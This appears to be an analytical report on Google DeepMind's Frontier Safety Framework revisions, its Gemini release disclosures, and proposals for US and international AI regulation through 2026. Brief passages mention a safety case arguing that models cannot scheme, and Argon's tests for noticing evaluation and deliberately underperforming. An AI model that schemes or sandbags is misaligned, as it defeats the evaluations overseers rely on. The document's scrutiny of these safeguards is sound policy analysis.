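The framework's coverage has grown, but several commitments have become harder to check. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what would put a model at the first ML R&D critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gave a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024 as its example. Version 3.1 gives no figure and replaces "can or has been used" with "has been used", so a model cannot reach this CCL until the acceleration has happened. Only the alert threshold could give Google time to prepare before then. The cyber CCL no longer includes its benchmark of a tenfold reduction in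 the cost of an attack.

The language on pausing has also softened. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind promised that if a model's capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols to keep the model from reaching a CCL without adequate safeguards. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 does not mention holds, but the remaining risk must still be acceptable before Google releases a model or develops it further, which could amount to a pause in practice.

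### Rivals, recommendations and unnamed judges

Google may consider what other companies have released when deciding whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker protections, releasing Gemini adds little risk, because a criminal can already use the rival's model. This reasoning is sound for a single company, since Google would lose customers and stop few attacks by holding Gemini back.

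The clause works badly as a rule for the whole industry. If every developer measures itself against the least careful one, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk grows. Dafoe's earlier research warned about this kind of race, and the clause makes it a reason to do less. The clause is limited, though, because Google doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards on AI research, where it considers the model's own tendencies.

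The security levels have a similar exception, which also covers AI research. Google may use less security than recommended if its protection matches or exceeds that of comparable models. This makes sense when a comparable model is free to download, because nobody needs to steal Google's. But the exception also applies when a rival's model is poorly guarded and has not yet been stolen, and a second poorly guarded model would give thieves another target.

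Google explains, in a passage carried over from its *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. In version 3.1 it recommends level 4 security for models that could automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. It also weighs protection against the harm to innovation. For the cyber CCL, it decides against higher security levels partly because defenders can automate too. Google is right that one careful company cannot protect the world from stolen models. Even so, a company that expects to be among the first to automate AI research could commit to that level of security without waiting for the others.

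The governance section is three sentences long and names no deciding body. Version 2.0 named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve response plans. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI writing in a personal capacity, notes that version 3.1 does not explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The post welcomes the TCLs and the stronger security, but finds the line between "significant" and "severe" harm unclear. It also notes that the document now refers to Google instead of Google DeepMind. The names may be missing because of a reorganisation within a larger company, but without them outsiders cannot hold anyone responsible.

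### Outside assessments

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored Google DeepMind at 20 per cent in July 2025, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, gave the company a C in December 2025, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which each got a C+. The institute's grade covers a company's safety practices in general, not the Framework specifically.

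Google's competitors have not set a high standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December comparison of twelve companies, found that a developer copying every best practice already in use would score 54 per cent, triple the median of about 18 per cent. It also criticised commitments so vague that nobody could tell whether a company had kept them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published the same month by METR, a non-profit that tests models, also covers twelve companies' policies, but it describes what they have in common and does not grade them. All these assessments predate version 3.1, which probably deserves a better mark for its TCLs and security and a worse one for naming no decision makers.

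Outsiders have also examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals while hiding this from their developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found new problems serious enough to affect what the case covers. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument that others could criticize, but version 3.1 allows it to approve a safety case without showing it to anyone outside the company.

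### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Fortune (2025), Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments and their results. In spring 2025, critics accused the company of breaking that promise.

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, calls it arguably the most capable model any company had released. Google published nothing about the model's safety tests. On 3 April Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no model card, a short public summary of a model and its testing, because the release was "experimental". In a Fortune story published on 9 April,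 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was coming.

The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and regular reports on dangerous capability evaluations, with one "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed the promise of regular evaluation reports from the card's introduction. The technical report followed in June. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the cyber CCL, though not the CCL itself.

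In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on each model, but outsiders cannot object in time if the public can use a model for weeks before seeing any test results. It would therefore be a weak defence for Google to argue that a late report still counted. Calling the model "experimental" did not make it any less available.

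The Framework would not have settled the dispute. Version 2.0, then in force, required approval of a safety case before "general availability" of a model that had reached a CCL, which left it unclear whether experimental releases were covered. Version 3.1 removes most of this uncertainty by covering all external releases except small, low-risk ones. It still does not commit Google to publishing test results when it releases a model. If a model reaches a CCL and poses a material risk to the public that Google has not mitigated, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

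### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its next generation of Gemini models much more cautiously. The company announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) on 30 September 2026 but did not yet open it to the public. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were trusted cybersecurity specialists in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

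According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the delay was meant to keep Argon away from hackers while Google collected feedback from testers. Google also trained Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The restriction does not by itself mean that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, because Google also applies safeguards below that level. Version 3.1 allows a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk, since the danger depends on who has the model as well as on what it can do.

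On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. This time Google explained its approach to the model's safety the same day, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, gives the full results in more than 90 pages. It covers Argon's assessment against the CCLs and TCLs, tests of its defences against jailbreaks, and whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately did badly. The CCL assessment for manipulation alone takes up about eleven pages.

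Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved. If this is right, Argon is below both ML R&D thresholds. Outsiders would find this hard to verify, because the best evidence is how fast Google's own researchers are progressing, and only Google can see that. Version 3.1 allows the company to rely on such evidence, on the reasonable grounds that nobody else is likely to put more effort into speeding up AI research with Google's models.

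The report has separate sections on independent outside testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. Google had been less open about its testers a year earlier. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* in November 2025, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had not named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3. He argued that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic facts on the day of release. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named three of them, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, when it announced a broader partnership with the UK AI Security Institute.

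Governments could in principle be the most independent testers, since they neither sell models nor depend on AI companies for contracts. Google voluntarily gave the United States government early access to Argon. Version 3.1 provides for involving governments "where appropriate" and lets Google decide when that is.

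## Proposals and positions on AI law and international oversight

In July 2023, Google DeepMind researchers helped write two papers, one on international bodies and one on national law, about institutions that would make some safety decisions in place of AI companies.

### Four international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines what national governments cannot do alone. Dafoe's co-authors include a researcher at OpenAI, several academics and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

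Some of the problems they identify come from dangers that cross borders. A criminal can use a model trained in one country to design a chemical weapon in another, so strict rules at home do not protect a country from lax ones abroad. Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects to gain power from AI has a reason not to regulate it. Other problems concern access to the benefits of AI. Poorer countries often lack the computing power and trained staff to use it well, and companies may not build products that work in their languages. Developers may also withhold products from countries whose rules are inconsistent or inadequate.

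The most modest of the four proposals is a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Experts from many countries would assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities so that governments could agree on the facts before any harm occurred. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI is thin by comparison, which leaves governments more room to push for conclusions that suit them. Ho and colleagues concede that a smaller, less official panel might respond faster.

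An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. The checks could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, partly like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear sites. The paper borrows an incentive from aviation, where states prohibit flights from places that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. States could similarly refuse AI from uncertified countries. However, international standards are slow to write, and a frontier model is outdated by the following year. States may also suspect each other of cheating, or fear that inspectors will learn their secrets.

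A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly, much as Gavi does with vaccines. More speculatively, it could offer its technology to countries that agree to limit military AI. But a model good enough to find and fix flaws in a power grid's software is also good enough to attack the grid. Many poor countries also need infrastructure, education and local businesses before a model can help them much, so development money might do more good elsewhere.

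The last proposal is an AI Safety Project, in which leading researchers would share computing power and access to companies' models, as physicists share the facilities at CERN. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, although they could hold posts at both. Companies would also be reluctant to give outsiders access to their model weights. Some research, such as designing evaluations, doesn't require the weights, but studying a model's internal workings does.

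Ho and his co-authors don't claim that these four are the best options, and their candour about the difficulties makes the paper more useful as a list of options than as a plan. They admit that monitoring between rival powers would be very difficult, and can only hope that the great powers turn out to share an interest in safety. The paper is weakest on the incentives for countries to join. Access to technology or computing power might persuade a country that depends on foreign AI, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China, whose rivalry is the kind of competition that Dafoe's theory says is hardest to escape.

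Barnhart later worked on a less ambitious forum, the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, she and Don Wallace, also of Google DeepMind, contributed to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a paper with thirty authors (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommended that the summits keep the governance of advanced AI as their core, with one track for leading AI countries and companies and another for a wider group to discuss public benefits. The Paris summit instead covered a wider range of subjects, including jobs and culture, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

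### Licences for frontier models

The paper on national law is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Barnhart was one of its six lead authors, and Ho was also an author. The authors thank Dafoe only for feedback, though people sometimes credit him with the paper too. They warn that not all of them endorse every claim.

They argue that frontier models need special rules for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in public hands, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. The authors propose three building blocks:

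- **Standards.** Developers, academics, safety and ethics experts, and consumer representatives would work out what safe development requires and keep revising it.
- **Visibility.** Companies would register and report on their frontier work, and the law would protect whistleblowers, so that regulators know what they are regulating.
- **Compliance.** Governments could start with voluntary certification, then give a regulator power to fine companies, and finally require a licence.

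A licence to release a model would work like drug approval, where a medicine must pass tests before a company can sell it. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to train a model, because thieves could steal it, or its developer could use it internally, before release. They thought licences might be excessive for the models of 2023 and would reserve them for cases where other methods look inadequate, but they expected self-regulation alone to be insufficient.

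One objection is that such rules entrench large firms. A company with hundreds of lawyers can afford a licensing process that would ruin a start-up, and it can supply the regulator with experts who then write rules in its favour. The authors acknowledge both dangers. They would limit the rules to a small class of expensive models, subsidise compliance for smaller developers and give governments power to act against abuses of market dominance. They also suggest independent expertise and "cooling off" periods before officials can move between the regulator and the companies, to reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

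This is a good answer for a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, since the rules would barely affect it, but it is less reassuring for a company that wants to compete with Google at the frontier. The main danger for that company is that established firms will help decide which models the rules cover and what models must do to pass the tests. The cost of complying is probably a lesser problem, because it is small compared with the cost of training.

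### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

By 2026 the debate had shifted to what kind of regulator the United States should have. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

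Hassabis published his alternative, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, a few weeks before he gave up running Google DeepMind. In it he proposed a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

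Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he had already proposed a similar idea in April and that Google adopted it in June. Google called its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Both plans use the same model and industry funding, but they differ in what the regulator would do.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body |
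|---|---|---|
| **Board** | Independent directors and industry representatives | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source representatives |
| **First task** | Oversee audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks | Test what models can do |
| **Who checks** | Professional audit firms | The body itself, with federal agencies and US National Laboratories on national security |
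| **When** | Once a year, with a statement from the company before each major release | Up to 30 days before release |
| **Later** | Audits against common standards, possibly of the models themselves | Models must pass before release in the US |

Under Hassabis's plan, a model from any country would count as frontier if it reached certain scores on regularly updated benchmarks, whether or not its weights were public. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It would first develop the tests with the companies, then write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

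Companies would share their models voluntarily until the testing was shown to work. Hassabis gave the review period as "up to 30 days", so a company could hand over a model three days before launch and still follow the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) incorrectly gives the period as at least 30 days.

Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", which Google's plan for frontier standards does not propose. This suggestion is the part of his essay closest to Dafoe's research, since a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. But Hassabis did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or how each company would know that the others had slowed. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break competition law, and Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for coordination on safety.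 Even with that exception, a foreign developer with no American customers could carry on.

The proposal quickly drew support, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

Many critics doubted that a regulator could be independent of the companies that paid for it. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told the trade publication CIO that self-regulation was "not viable". FINRA's record gives some support to this view. Kahn cites a consultancy's review of the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA had labelled none, while the consultancy found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

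In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA never had.

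Thomas defends the FINRA model by arguing that a government agency is no longer independent either, now that the president can dismiss its leaders at will. A private board with long, staggered terms and an independent majority could be harder to control. He also notes that Congress is unlikely to let civil servants earn $1 million a year, roughly the going salary for good AI engineers. But he considers enforcement the least developed part of all these proposals, because they do not cover what happens when a company disputes or ignores a finding.

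Bengio, who had co-written the 2023 paper on international institutions, focused on the voluntary start. He understood the pragmatic argument for it but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would skip the voluntary stage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that has the power to block models from the day it opens. Bengio's objection seems the most serious, because Congress can reform a regulator that is too friendly to industry, but a voluntary regulator loses its access as soon as a company dislikes its findings.

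A further weakness of Google's plan is that companies with vague rules could easily pass the early audits, which would check whether a company had followed its own published framework. The company could also respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO confidentially. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that Google wants the regulator to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". He would require public summaries of the audits and a public-interest majority on the board.

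No public record shows that Dafoe's group contributed to Hassabis's proposal. Hassabis signed the essay alone and named no contributors. The DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, republished it with a notice that its essays are not Google's official view. The evidence that the group contributed to the FARO is slightly stronger. Google acknowledges drawing on Google DeepMind's "frontier governance work" but does not name a team. Dafoe uses the same term for one of his team's three pillars. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Ho and his co-authors thanked him, among others, for discussion and input in 2023, so he probably knew the group's research, but that does not show that he used it.

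### Google's response to actual rules

Google has accepted voluntary commitments more readily than laws. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that promised the White House they would test models before release and protect their weights. Days later it founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to share safety research and good practice. It joined the Seoul commitments in 2024.

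That summer, Google opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could enable attacks on infrastructure or mass-casualty weapons, and to disclose when they would shut a model down. It would also have made them liable for catastrophic harm. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the worst places in the world to build and release AI.

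A California State Assembly committee responded to the bill's critics by saying that its requirements were "not onerous" and applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Google had already promised much of the testing in its own Framework, so the bill would mainly have added liability and a state agency to oversee the work. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, arguing that the science of testing was still at an early stage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

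In its 13 March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google called for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. It opposed making developers responsible for what users do with their models, because developers often cannot see or control this. It also warned that broad disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or help people get around safeguards.

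Google was more accommodating in Europe. On 30 July 2025, Walker announced that it would sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. He hoped the code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools, but worried that the code and the Act might slow AI in Europe by departing from copyright law, delaying approvals and exposing trade secrets. Signing is weak evidence that Google welcomed the rules, because the Act would have applied to it either way.

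Google's position on SB 53, California's next attempt, is unclear. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports and send the state assessments of potential risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said in a press release on the California State Senate website that it wrote into law commitments Google and others had already made. Google wrote in its 2026 white paper that it had supported state legislation on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. That description fits SB 53 well, but Google did not name the law and was writing months after Newsom signed it.

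These positions suggest that Google will accept duties close to what it already does but resists liability for what others do with its models. They fall well short of the licences that Barnhart and Ho's paper considered, although the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan would be close to a licence.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Google's explanation is an example of the pressure Dafoe describes, in which competitors' choices lead a company to weaken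 a commitment it once thought worth keeping.

Google's interests also conflict with Hassabis's warnings on open models. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, which anyone can download and modify, and his proposed Standards Body would exempt them unless they met the frontier benchmarks. Yet he told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

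### The accord of September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Hassabis's support was consistent with his July essay, but he no longer ran Google DeepMind, and his support did not commit Google to any delay.

On 29 September Google joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that companies signed with President Trump. Google did not commit to slowing down. On 3 December the White House set the accord's first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December.

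The requirement to have an auditor is the more significant one, since Google already has several safety teams. It resembles the audits Google proposed in June. But the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so for at least its first month, Google's auditor may have little to check the company against except Google's own Framework.
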